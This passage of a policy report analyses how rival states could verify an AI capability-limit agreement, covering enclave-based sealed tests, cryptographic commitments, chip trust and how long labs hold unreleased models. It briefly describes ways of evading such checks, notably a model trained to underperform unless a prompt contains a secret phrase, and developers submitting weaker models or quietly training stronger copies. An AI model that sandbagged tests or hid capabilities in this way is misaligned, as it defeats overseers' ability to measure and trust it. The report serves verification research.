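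Inspections carry risks too. Inspectors would learn how many chips a state has, where they are and how much of the time they are in use, all of which could help a rival's military planners. Re-running jobs would be the riskiest step because inspectors need the code and training data. If the trusted data centre leaked, the rival would get the training recipe, a far greater loss than a few days of black-box testing would cause.

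A state with the strongest unreleased models therefore has reason to prefer inspectors who only count chips and limit connections, and to resist re-running. The United States is probably in that position. China might prefer early tests. Many of its companies publish their weights anyway, and Washington would learn from a chip count how many advanced chips had reached China despite American export controls, and which data centres to search for them.

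## The case for sealed tests of unreleased models

Inspectors who count chips can tell how much computing a rival has done, but only a test can show what the rival's newest model can do. In a sealed test, evaluators would examine that model before release and tell their government only whether it passed or failed. If this worked, the government would learn of a breach within weeks, and the developer would keep its weights, scores and methods secret.

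Evaluators also have secrets to protect. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that a test loses its value if its questions leak. A government's hacking tests might also show a rival which weaknesses the government knows about.

### How a sealed test would run

The test would run in a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a protected part of a computer that keeps data secret even from the people who operate the machine. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how this works. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to sign messages, and anyone can check the signatures against the manufacturer's published certificates. The chip also encrypts the enclave's memory, so a technician who opened the machine and copied the memory would get only scrambled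 data. The encryption key is temporary, and the chip destroys it when the enclave stops.

Before either side sends anything, the chip signs a hash of the software in the enclave. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and any change to the file gives a different one. If the signed hash matches the hash of a program both sides have inspected, they know the enclave is running that program.

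Two millionaires could use such a machine to find out who is richer without telling each other how much they have. The program would take both bank balances, name the richer person and delete everything else. A sealed test would compare a model's score with a pass mark in the same way. Two states could combine the procedure in *Double Blind Evals* with a check at release that Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed for ordinary audits:

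1. The two governments agree on the subject of the test, the number of attempts and the pass mark. The evaluator writes the test program with the help of a mock model, which accepts the same commands as the real one but contains nothing secret.
2. One side starts the enclave. Each side asks the chip for its signed hash and includes a fresh random number in the request, so that nobody can pass off an old reply as a new one.
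3. The developer sends the model and the evaluator sends the questions, both encrypted. Neither can read what the other has sent.
4. Both sides approve the code. The enclave runs nothing without both approvals.
5. The enclave runs the test, reports pass or fail, records a hash of the model and shuts down.
6. When the company releases the model, evaluators check that its hash matches the recorded one.

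The approvals in step 4 are awkward because the code may be secret. The program that runs a model can show how the developer built the model. Trask and colleagues therefore let each side black out parts of its code. The enclave checks that the hidden parts use only approved functions, such as adding two tables of numbers, and that none of those functions can send data out.

### What one word gives away

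In the earlier illustration, unsealed tests three months before release gave the rival a 2.4-month head start on everything the tests revealed. A sealed test would limit that head start to the result. A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information, but it can still be very useful.

When a model fails, the rival learns that someone has built the forbidden ability, which could encourage it to try the same. The agreement exists to expose such breaches, so a state that signs it has accepted that risk. A pass can also reveal information if states submit only their strongest models. Suppose a company must submit a model once its own tests put it at 80% of the limit. If a model is submitted and passes, the rival learns that a model between 80% and 100% of the limit exists, and roughly when the company finished it. A few such results in a row would show how fast the company is improving.

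States could hide whether a company has a new model by testing on a fixed schedule. Each company might submit a model on the first of every month, and send an old one if it had nothing new. The enclave would have to mix a new random number into each recorded hash, because otherwise an old model would have the same hash each time, revealing that it was not new.

The agreement would also have to keep the pass mark the same for every test. An evaluator who could change it each time could halve the range of possible scores with every test, so ten tests would narrow a 1,600-point scale to less than two points.

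Hidden questions create another risk, because the evaluator could use the one-word answer to learn something the test was not meant to reveal. A test that was supposed to measure general hacking ability might consist entirely of questions about one of the rival's own military systems. *The GPT Dilemma* (2024) gives the example of a state that might want to hide its model's ability to detect the movements of a mobile nuclear launcher. To prevent such abuse, the enclave could draw questions at random from a large pool, and the evaluator could be required to disclose the questions used after the model's release.

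### Locking the result until release

A government that objects even to a one-word disclosure could agree to run the test early and keep the result sealed until later. The closest published proposal is *safety cases we can check together 2*, a post on the forum LessWrong about convincing the public. A company would record its safety tests in an enclave, place an identical copy of the model in escrow, and reveal the copy on a schedule fixed in advance, for example once public models were ahead of it on every risk the company tracks.

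Two rival states could lock a test result before a model's release. The enclave would write the scores, the model's answers and the model's hash into a file, add a long random number, and publish only a hash of the whole file. On the day of release, the developer would publish the file, and anyone could recalculate the hash to confirm that nobody had changed the contents. Without the random number, if the file contained only the word "pass" or "fail", a rival could hash both words and see which one matched.

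Cryptographers call a published hash of sealed contents a commitment. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) lists the two properties it needs: the hash reveals nothing about the contents, and its owner cannot later substitute different contents that match it.

Arms-control researchers have considered cryptographic commitments for decades. According to *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025), Richard Garwin proposed them in 1990 for declarations of NATO and Soviet forces in Europe. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) applied the idea to North Korea. The United States wanted a complete list of North Korea's nuclear sites, but the list could become a target list if the talks failed. Under the scheme, North Korea would commit to the whole list at the start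 and reveal one site at a time as negotiations advanced.

The table uses the earlier example of a model that crosses the limit on 1 March and comes out on 1 June. It assumes that a test takes 20 business days and that the company submits the model.

| Kind of test | When the rival learns of the breach | What the rival learns before release |
|---|---|---|
| Unsealed, before release | Late March | The model's abilities and scores, and weak points in its safeguards |
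| Sealed, before release | Late March | That a model exists and failed |
| Before release, with the result locked until release | 1 June | At most, that a test took place |
| After release | Late June | Nothing |

Locking the result saves only a month compared with testing after release, but it leaves better evidence. The file records what the model could do in March, so the company cannot claim that the model crossed the limit by accident in the last week before launch. The agreement could also require the file to be opened at release or after six months, whichever comes first, so that no submitted model stays hidden indefinitely. At the 4.2-month doubling time used earlier, a six-month deadline would allow an overshoot by a factor of up to 2.7, and a three-month deadline up to 1.6.

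A state that failed the test might refuse to open the file. The agreement could count a refusal as a breach, or the enclave could split the key among five other countries so that any three could open the file together. Splitting the key would protect against a refusal, but three of those countries could also agree to open the file early.

States could combine the two methods by having the enclave report pass or fail immediately and keep the detailed results locked until later. Evaluators could then read the model's answers to see whether it had cheated or the test had been too easy.

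### What the pilots have achieved

Anthropic and Britain's institute tried out an enclave in 2024 with OpenMined, a non-profit whose PySyft software handles the approvals. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the partners used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset in place of their real secrets. The process took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call. Loading the material and running the test took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on and approving the code. The evaluators could see the model's whole design, which would be unacceptable for a secret model.

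Schnabl and colleagues, at the University of Cambridge, built a prototype that could also check whether a model in use is the one that was audited. It links the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions to a score in a public log. When a customer later uses the model, the enclave refuses to run weights with a different hash. The prototype ran a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, on ordinary processors, about 100 times more slowly than a graphics chip would. The researchers also had to compress the model, which scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge benchmark, compared with 58.9% for a less compressed version on a graphics chip. Under a capability limit, a gap like that could let a model pass when its less compressed version would fail.

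Google ran the first such test in which both sides had real secrets to protect. In August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outside evaluators had tested a closed Gemini model with confidential questions. The Singapore AI Safety Institute asked about harmful content in a Singaporean context. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, used unpublished questions on subjects such as weapons and cyberattacks. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the weights, and Google could not see the questions or answers.

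The pilot tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model that was already public. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025) dates from July 2025, more than a year before the announcement. AVERI's staff decrypted and scored the answers, so the pilot kept the weights and questions secret but not the model's abilities, which a state would most want to hide before release. A test that revealed only a pass or fail would need a program inside the enclave to score the answers. That should be easier for hacking, where an attack either works or doesn't, than for advice on biology.

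Google's engineers could not rebuild the model's software from open-source parts in time, so AVERI agreed to run some code it could not inspect. Google also owned the cloud and the service that verified the enclave's signature. AVERI could accept these conditions from a company it was working with, but a Chinese ministry testing an American model probably would not.

### Whether rival states could trust the chips

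In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart rated the feasibility of matching a tested model to a deployed one inside enclaves as medium, and estimated that it would take one to four years. They wrote in November 2024 that the technology was very close to ready and that engineers knew how to solve the problem in principle. Progress since then fits that estimate.

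Their main doubt was whether the chips could withstand attacks by a state. Google used NVIDIA's H100 chip. NVIDIA did not design the chip's protections to stop advanced physical attacks, and they had seen little real-world testing. Scher and Thiergart did not know whether engineers could secure existing chips well enough or whether states would need new ones. They thought that if the flaws could not be fixed, it could take several years before anyone could be highly confident that evaluators had tested the right model and that nothing had leaked.

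That doubt remained in 2026. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, concludes that signatures from chips in a data centre that a state-level adversary controls are probably not enough on their own.

The risks therefore depend on where the machine is. If it is in the developer's country, the weights stay there, but the developer's government can open the machine and try to fake a passing result. If it is in the evaluator's country, a faked pass is much less likely, but the evaluator's government can try to extract the weights. Theft of the weights is worse for the developer because it can't be undone, whereas a false pass may be discovered when the model is released.

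The enclave's users also have to trust the chip maker, AMD or Intel, because the lowest layer of the chip's software is closed. Trask and colleagues describe the enclave's protection as strong unless the cloud provider and the chip maker work together. AMD, Intel and NVIDIA are all American, and Beijing might suspect that Washington could order them to help break that protection.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several makers' hardware. This makes a false result harder to produce but a leak more likely, because one compromised chip is enough to expose the model. If each of k kinds of chip independently has a chance b of being compromised, then:

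chance that every result is false = b^k

chance that at least one chip leaks = 1 − (1 − b)^k

If b is 10% and the test uses three kinds of chip, the chance of a false result on all three falls to 0.1%, but the chance of a leak rises to 27%. A state might test a model on several kinds of chip if it plans to publish the model, and on only one kind if it wants to keep the weights secret.

Size is a more ordinary obstacle. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a model with two terabytes of weights would fill at least 25 of them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that, until enclaves work reliably across whole clusters, they are suited to checks on a single chip. A larger test would also leak more. The 2024 pilot's researchers warned that the timing of messages between chips could reveal secrets about a model. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells secure computing, says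 developers can consider even the size of the weights highly sensitive.

### Testing without trusted chips

If neither government trusts the chips, they could try using a data centre on neutral ground, where each could post guards, inspect the cables, watch the cameras and bring its models or questions. A site for testing could be much smaller than one for checking training runs, because a few dozen chips can run even a very large model. It would also suit tests in which evaluators retrain a model or study its internals, because such tests are hard to describe in advance in approved code. Scher and Thiergart warn that it may still be difficult to confirm that the developer has brought the right model.

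An international body could run the site, but much would depend on its rules for sharing information. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would set up a joint technical body and require it to give the United States and China all the information it receives or generates. Under that rule, no test could stay sealed from the two governments with the most reason to want each other's secrets. A testing body would have to keep that information from both governments and employ staff whom neither could pressure.

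The simplest option is to send inspectors to watch the developer's own tests. Under the INF Treaty, American and Soviet inspectors counted missiles, checked serial numbers and watched the other side destroy its weapons. According to *The GPT Dilemma*, these inspections gave enough information for verification while limiting the risk to other secrets. A hash could identify a model as a serial number identifies a missile. Inspectors could calculate it themselves before the test and again at release.

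An inspector who watches a test sees the scores as well as the result. Scher and Thiergart mention inspectors who live on site and have limited contact with home, which would slow a leak but not stop it. Inspectors might also be unsure whether the code on the screen was the code that was running. Still, inspectors need no new technology, so states could start with them while engineers worked on better chips.

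### When a pass may be wrong

A sealed test makes elicitation harder because evaluators can't read the model's answers and adjust their prompts as they go, so they have to write everything in advance. They also can't check the answers for signs of cheating, the way METR's staff do.

Running more attempts solves part of the problem. A model that succeeds one time in 20 will often fail 10 attempts in a row, but it will fail 50 in a row only about 8% of the time. Extra attempts take computing time but reveal nothing more to the evaluator.

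Repeated attempts do not help against deliberate underperformance, because a developer could train a model to do badly unless the question contains a secret phrase. An enclave could retrain the model on the evaluator's hidden examples before testing it, which might bring out the ability without revealing the weights. Scher and Thiergart thought it might be impossible to prove sufficient elicitation for very advanced systems.

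Under a capability limit, the developer should also have to record the model's hash before the evaluator sends the questions. Otherwise, it could prepare a model for the test. The certification procedure that *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes allows this, because the provider sees the test data before it commits to a model.

A model may also change between the test and the release. Developers often keep training until shortly before launch, and this can change what a model is able to do. Of the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview, only the later one completed the simulated Cooling Tower attack. A hash would show that a file had changed but not by how much, because correcting a single number and training for another month both produce a completely new hash. The safest rule would be to repeat the sealed test after every change. A less strict rule would allow small changes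 without a retest, but it would need a fingerprint that stays similar when the model does. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes such a fingerprint, meant to let evaluators link a later checkpoint to one the developer had recorded. But a small change in the weights can bring out a dangerous ability, so the states would still have to retest some changed models.

Checking the released model is easy if the company publishes the weights, because outsiders can calculate the hash, although a compressed copy would have a different one. With a closed model, outsiders see only the answers. *Silent Updates* (2026) examined nine AI providers and found that public documents and ordinary customer access were generally not enough to confirm that a company was serving the model that evaluators had tested.

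Companies could close this gap by running released models in enclaves that sign each answer. Participants in the AViD workshop thought current methods could probably prove which version of a model is running, and that customers would value this proof. Anthropic has publicly committed to building a prototype. Until such systems exist, evaluators can repeat the sealed test's questions through an ordinary account and compare the results, although safeguards on the public version may distort the comparison.

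### Proving that nothing stronger was withheld

Like any early test, a sealed one covers only the models that a company submits, and a company that has broken the limit can submit a weaker one. A government should therefore let a pass change its mind only a little. Let c be its estimate, before the test, of the chance that the rival has a forbidden model. Let s be the chance that a rival with such a model still gets a pass, because it submits a weaker model and nothing else exposes the stronger one. If a rival without a forbidden model always passes, then:

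chance of a forbidden model after a pass = cs / (cs + 1 − c)

Suppose the government initially puts the chance that the rival is cheating at 20%. If a cheat can almost always hide its best model, and so has a 95% chance of passing, a pass lowers the government's estimate only to 19%. If chip accounting and whistleblowers would catch most cheats, so that a cheat has a 30% chance of passing, a pass lowers it to 7%. Most of the value of a sealed test therefore depends on the rest of the verification system.

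The proposal for North Korea suggests how states could make hiding a model riskier. Philippe and colleagues laid a grid of about 151,000 points over a map of the country and gave each point a slot in the locked declaration, even if nothing was there. If the United States suspected a secret site, it could name the location, and North Korea would have to show whether it had listed a site there. An unlisted site would lead to a special inspection, so North Korea would have a reason to make the list complete from the start.

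The declaration uses a Merkle tree. A computer hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash remains, which the state publishes. To prove later what one entry contained without revealing the others, the state discloses that entry and one neighbouring hash from each level of the tree.

As another illustration, two states could lock a list of their AI models in the same way. Each company would add the hash of every model when it finished training it. If a model later came out, leaked or appeared in an intelligence report, the state would have to show that the model was on the list. An unlisted model would prove a breach, even if the company claimed to have trained it the week before and could produce a passing score.

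Models have no locations, so a list of them has no empty slots to check. But states could keep a list with one slot per data centre per day, recording what its chips did. Fifty data centres would need 18,250 slots a year, and opening one slot would take only 15 neighbouring hashes. Inspectors could pick a day at random, open the slot and check the record by re-running part of the work, as in chip accounting. Scher and Thiergart describe how to connect such records to the tests. Inspectors would re-run part of a training run and check that the run ends with the model the developer submitted.

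These records would be least useful when making a stronger model takes little additional computing. A company could submit a model, pass the test and then continue training a copy for a few weeks on chips that it had logged as serving customers. The list would help only if the copy later came to light. Widely used models usually do, because outsiders can see their effects on businesses or armies. Scher and Thiergart name AI development and cyber operations as uses that may be hard to detect, and a state could gain a great deal from a secret model in either.

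## How far unreleased models run ahead, and how long a lead lasts

Keeping a model secret is useful only while it can do things that a rival's models can't. How much is lost through early access therefore depends on how long companies hold a model before the public gets one as good, and on how long a rival country takes to catch up. In 2026 American companies held several strong models for at least seven weeks, and Anthropic had one in heavy internal use that it did not plan to release. These holding periods are minimums because companies announce when they release a model but rarely when it first worked. The best downloadable Chinese models were roughly four to eight months behind the American models on sale.

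### What companies had before the public did

Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented case of a developer holding back a model. In its system card of 7 April 2026, Anthropic reported a "striking leap" in scores on many benchmarks but judged the model too dangerous for general release. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026) reports that on 28 May the company announced "swift progress" on safeguards and promised all customers models with comparable hacking abilities within weeks. Fable 5 came out on 9 June, 63 days after the system card.

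Fable 5's release ended the wait for some abilities but not others. Anthropic built Fable 5 on a new model, so Mythos Preview itself never reached the public, and Fable 5's safeguards still blocked the strongest hacking abilities. People who wanted such a model for ordinary programming waited about nine weeks, but a foreign evaluator who wanted to measure its hacking ability through a customer account was still waiting after the release.

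OpenAI's best evidence comes from mathematics. On 20 May OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős. Mathematicians had long believed that, among n points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart could grow only slightly faster than n. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, for a fixed δ greater than zero, and the Princeton mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. OpenAI described the model as a general-purpose reasoner with no special training for mathematics, so it could plausibly have become a product later.

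OpenAI did not say which product it meant. It launched the GPT-5.6 family on 9 July, alongside its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). If one of those models was as capable as the May model, the holding period was at least 50 days. If the public had to wait for GPT-6 Astra, whose release began on 3 September, the holding period was at least 106 days.

One result supports the shorter figure. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem* reports that a member of the GPT-5.6 family proved the cycle double cover conjecture in graph theory in just under an hour, using 64 subagents in parallel. But a single proof is only rough evidence, because a model can solve one open problem and fail on another that looks no harder. Both counts also start from the May announcement. Outside mathematicians had by then checked the proof announced that day and written a companion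 paper, so the model had already been working for some time.

In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI later credited an unreleased internal version of Astra with ten results, including one on a lattice problem related to post-quantum cryptography. At GPT-5.6 Sol's price, the tokens needed to find the solutions would have cost about $2,000. Many university departments could have paid that, but outsiders had no access to the model.

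Astra's release shows why a company may delay a model. OpenAI slowed the release to add safety testing after deciding that the model might reach the company's "critical" threshold for hacking, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A model at that level could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. On 3 September OpenAI gave Astra to a limited set of organisations and promised it to paying customers "in the coming days". Only a small group of trusted testers got access to its strongest hacking abilities.

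OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed releasing the models whose hacking abilities worried them most. A capability limit would cover the same abilities, so the average delay across all releases would understate how long developers hold back the models that matter for verification.

### A model that Anthropic does not plan to release

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a stronger internal model, which it calls Model 2, in its *Risk Report* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff use the model "heavily" for coding, longer independent tasks and generating data, and that the company has no plans to release it. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains many exploratory versions that it doesn't intend to release.

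Lü (2026) reports Anthropic's two measures of Model 2's lead in *Chinese models close behind as Anthropic discloses a new model and safety incidents before its IPO*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. On CoBench, an internal test of 449 real problems from Anthropic's research and development, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic estimates that a system able to replace its technical staff completely would score at least 85%. On an index that combines many benchmarks into one number, Model 2 was only about 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, with a wide margin of error.

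The two measures rank the older models differently. Mythos 5 beat the earlier Mythos Preview on the index but did worse on CoBench, which measures the work Anthropic most wants to speed up. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz converted Model 2's 1.5-point lead into about a month of progress, but guessed that this was too low because Anthropic had probably not trained the model in a wide range of general skills. Anthropic called the gain smaller than the jump from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. It was also less confident than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer register improvements.

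Even a small lead could matter under an agreement. If two states had set a limit of 60% on CoBench, Model 2 would have exceeded it while Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview stayed under it, so tests of released models would have found no violation. Outsiders learned of Model 2 because Anthropic chose to describe it in the Risk Report. The report came out on 14 August and covered events only up to 15 July, so the model was at least 30 days old when the public heard of it.

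Anthropic also judged that AI had considerably sped up its research but had not yet doubled the pace. A company can therefore extend its lead by using a model privately before release. For example, if a model made research 1.5 times as fast, six months of exclusive use would yield nine months' worth of progress, three more than without it.

### The cryptography findings of December

The holding period is hardest to measure when secrecy is most important. In their joint statement of 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic wrote that researchers had found the weaknesses "in recent months", but they withheld the exact dates and the names of the models. The US government already knew, and on 2 December it mentioned the discoveries in an announcement urging a faster move to post-quantum standards, which the weaknesses don't affect. The models were unreleased when they found the flaws, so the wait for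 their release had lasted an unknown number of months, with no announced end.

An outsider could have seen the direction earlier from Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published on 28 July, which reported two attacks that the company's researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One seriously weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other works on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use, but the December findings concern cryptography that protects the internet today.

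The July results came out 16 weeks after Mythos Preview's limited release. Anthropic may have made the discoveries sooner and waited to publish. If it didn't, Anthropic itself needed months to learn what its model could do, and a foreign team with 20 business days might well have missed it. Early access would then reveal less than its critics fear, but a passing score would also be weaker evidence than its supporters hope.

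The December findings also suggest that a lead can be short when laboratories have models of similar strength. Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses separately in the same few months, and the joint statement warns that American laboratories are "not the only research labs". The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, whom the companies cite, argues that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. But a laboratory months behind the two companies might take much longer to find such weaknesses.

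Both companies are adding safeguards to their commercial and internal models to keep them from helping anyone develop such attacks, so customers may never see this ability even if the models are released.

| Model | First dated sign of it | When the public got it or something comparable | Holding period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026, limited release | 9 June, when Fable 5 came out with safeguards | At least 63 days |
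| OpenAI's May model | 20 May, announcement of the proof | 9 July if GPT-5.6 was its equal, or from 3 September if only Astra was | At least 50 or 106 days |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | 15 July, the last day the Risk Report covers | No release planned as of August | Open-ended |
| The models behind the cryptography findings | Some time in the months before 5 December | No release announced with the findings | Unknown |

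### What AI researchers expected

Holding periods could grow once models do much of the work of AI research. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, in August and September 2025, before most of these cases came to light. When asked what companies would do with such models, 20 gave a clear answer. Ten expected companies to keep the models internal, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or on government intervention. Seventeen of the 25 made a looser prediction, that companies or governments will increasingly reserve models with advanced coding or research skills for themselves.

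Twelve participants mentioned competition as a reason to keep a model private, since a company that sells a research tool also speeds up its rivals. Ten mentioned computing power, because a chip serving customers can't run experiments. One estimated that $100,000 of computing might do research worth $1 million in salaries. Ten mentioned the need for money as a reason to release a model, and a startup founder said the big laboratories have to raise another $20 billion every year. Three doubted that companies could keep such abilities to themselves, given spying, staff who change jobs and rivals who make the same discoveries.

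One participant predicted that a company would train a large model, keep it unreleased, and sell cheaper models trained on its answers. If so, evaluators with customer accounts would always be testing a weaker model than the one in the laboratory.

The interviews are weak evidence about the industry as a whole. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and recruited ten of the 25 interviewees through personal contacts and recommendations. Even if the 20 were a random sample, an even split would be consistent with a true share from 27% to 73%. Claude sorted the answers into categories for the charts, and no second researcher checked the theme coding.

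Events have since fit both predictions: Anthropic sold Fable 5 and withheld Model 2. Holding back a model for safety reasons also predates the forecasts. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research and testing before it released GPT-4 in 2023. For a rival state, the most important detail may be that participants generally used "internal" to mean withheld from the public, not necessarily from the company's own government.

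### How long China takes to match a released model

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), has the most careful estimate of the gap between countries. AISI gave open-weight and closed models the same hacking tests, matched each open model to the closed model with the most similar results, and counted the months between their releases. The two open models it tested in 2026, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, are Chinese, and the closed ones are American.

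The main test has 70 short tasks, ranging from 18 for technically minded beginners to eight for people with at least ten years' experience. Each model got five attempts per task, under AISI's usual token cap. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The closest matches stayed the same when AISI used its full set of 96 tasks and 20 times as many tokens.

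The gap was wider on "The Last Ones", the simulated attack on a company network, which each model attempted ten times. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the best closed model at hacking even when it was new. AISI's headline range of four to seven months therefore describes the better of the two Chinese models, since V4 Pro was further behind on this test. AISI gives the simulated attacks less weight because it has fewer of them. A model may also get stuck because it cannot follow a long plan, rather than because it lacks hacking skill.

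In unpublished tests of open models released between January and September 2025, AISI had found a gap of six to ten months. Other estimates for 2026 are similar to its new one. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, using outside data, gives four to eight months for open models in general. The American testing centre's figure for V4 Pro, about eight months, is at the top of that range. In June, Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, put the gap at five to seven months, according to *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026).

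AISI cautioned that it could not predict from its result whether open models would match the exceptional jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. GLM-5.3, an open model that Anthropic compared to Mythos Preview, came close when it was released on 14 August, a little over four months after Mythos Preview's limited release. The gap is only about two months if counted from 9 June, when Fable 5 became publicly available.

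Chinese models could fall further behind in ability even as their lag in months shrinks. At AISI's 4.7-month doubling time for hacking tasks, a lead of six to ten months amounts to a factor of 2.4 to 4.4, and a lead of four to seven months to a factor of 1.8 to 2.8. But if progress has since doubled in speed, as METR's work at Anthropic suggests, the shorter lead amounts to a factor of 3.3 to 7.9.

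Catching up is also worth more when the follower's model is cheaper to run, because a government can make many more attempts for the same money. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, while the Chinese model V4 Pro cost $0.28 and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

### Adding the two gaps together

AISI compares release dates, so its figure leaves out the time that companies held their models beforehand. Let G be the gap between two releases, A the number of months the American company had its model before release, and C the same figure for the Chinese company. The real lead is then:

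lead = G + A − C

If G is five months, the real lead is seven months when the American company held its model for three months and the Chinese company held its own for one. The lead is five months if both held their models for two months, and only one month if the American company released its model at once and the Chinese company held its own for four. The dated cases above give a rough idea of A, but there is almost no evidence for C. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 within two months of each other, which suggests that some Chinese companies don't hold models for long, but it doesn't rule out a better unreleased model.

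In the known cases where a comparable American model came out, its developer had mostly held it back for less than the four to eight months that Chinese developers needed to match it. An evaluator from Beijing with early access would typically learn of an ability two or three months before the public, but Chinese companies would still need several more months to build it. In that time the knowledge would mostly help China's network defenders and guide its researchers. For a model like Model 2, which has no release date, the head start would last until China built something as good.

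The longer a company holds a model before release, the larger the head start its government gives away by allowing early testing, and the less useful late testing is to the state that is checking. By the earlier formulas, lengthening a hold from two months to six triples the head start given away by testing at the beginning of the hold. At the 4.7-month doubling time, it also raises a cheating company's overshoot from a factor of about 1.3 to 2.4. The choice between early and late access therefore matters little when holds are short and a great deal when they are long, but the measurements can't settle which risk a government should prefer.

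### Why the estimates lean one way or another

Companies choose what to reveal about unreleased models. OpenAI tried its May model on a collection of Erdős problems and announced a success, which shows the model at its best. Anthropic described Model 2 shortly before its stock-market listing, and Lü interpreted the disclosure as a signal to investors that the company was still ahead. Under a capability limit, companies would instead have an incentive to make their models look weaker. The published cases could therefore make unreleased models look stronger than they are, while leaving out most of those models.

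Averaging only the cases that have ended also underestimates the typical wait, because it leaves out models that are still unreleased, including Model 2 and the models behind the cryptography findings. These are the models that a late-access agreement is most likely to miss.

AISI's tests probably make China look slightly further behind the US than it is, because AISI made no special effort to bring out the open models' abilities. Unreleased Chinese models would shorten the real gap further, and unreleased American ones would lengthen it. AISI tested only hacking and warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities. A country five months behind at hacking could be two or ten months behind in biology.

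### What data would settle the question

Companies already have most of the missing dates. For each large model, they could record when it first worked, when staff began using it, when outsiders first tested it, and when it reached selected customers and then the public. Anthropic's Risk Report has a section on the review the company carries out before deploying a model internally, so Anthropic presumably knows the internal deployment date of every model it reviews. A company could publish the dates six months late, when most would no longer help a competitor.

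Finding out when the public got a model as good as an internal one would take test scores as well as dates. Each company would have to give the same test to every internal model, when staff first used it, and to every released model. The holding period at a given score is the time from when an internal model first reaches it to when a released model first does. If an internal model first scored 55 on 1 March, and the first released model to score 55 came out on 15 May, the holding period at that score is two and a half months. Statisticians could include scores that no released model has yet reached by treating them as waits still in progress, as medical researchers do with patients who are alive when a study ends.

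AISI and its American counterpart could start sooner by publishing the average time between receiving a model and its release. That figure would understate the delay before release, because developers often hand a model over only days before launch, but it would still show whether the delay is growing. Outside auditors would have to check any company's own records, since a company hiding a model could leave it off the list.

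The largest gap in the evidence is on the Chinese side. Without the same records from Chinese companies, Washington can't tell whether the real lead is one month or seven when releases are five months apart. If checked records from both countries showed that nearly all strong models came out within two months of being finished, testing after release would be enough for most limits. A few models held for a year would weaken that conclusion, even if the average stayed low, because a government that wanted to cheat would choose to hold its models that long.

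## What governments guarded in 2026

A government's conduct can show how much it minds foreigners seeing a model early, which release dates and test scores can't. Between June and October 2026, the US government decided several times who could use or test a new American model, and in what order. Those decisions mostly affected customers and allies, but they show which kinds of access American officials protected, for how long, and what reasons they gave.

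### Thirty days for Washington

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that lets the American government see the AI models best at hacking before anyone else outside the companies that built them. Agencies had 60 days to develop a classified test of hacking ability and a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. Companies take part voluntarily, and the order cannot be used to create a mandatory licence for new models.

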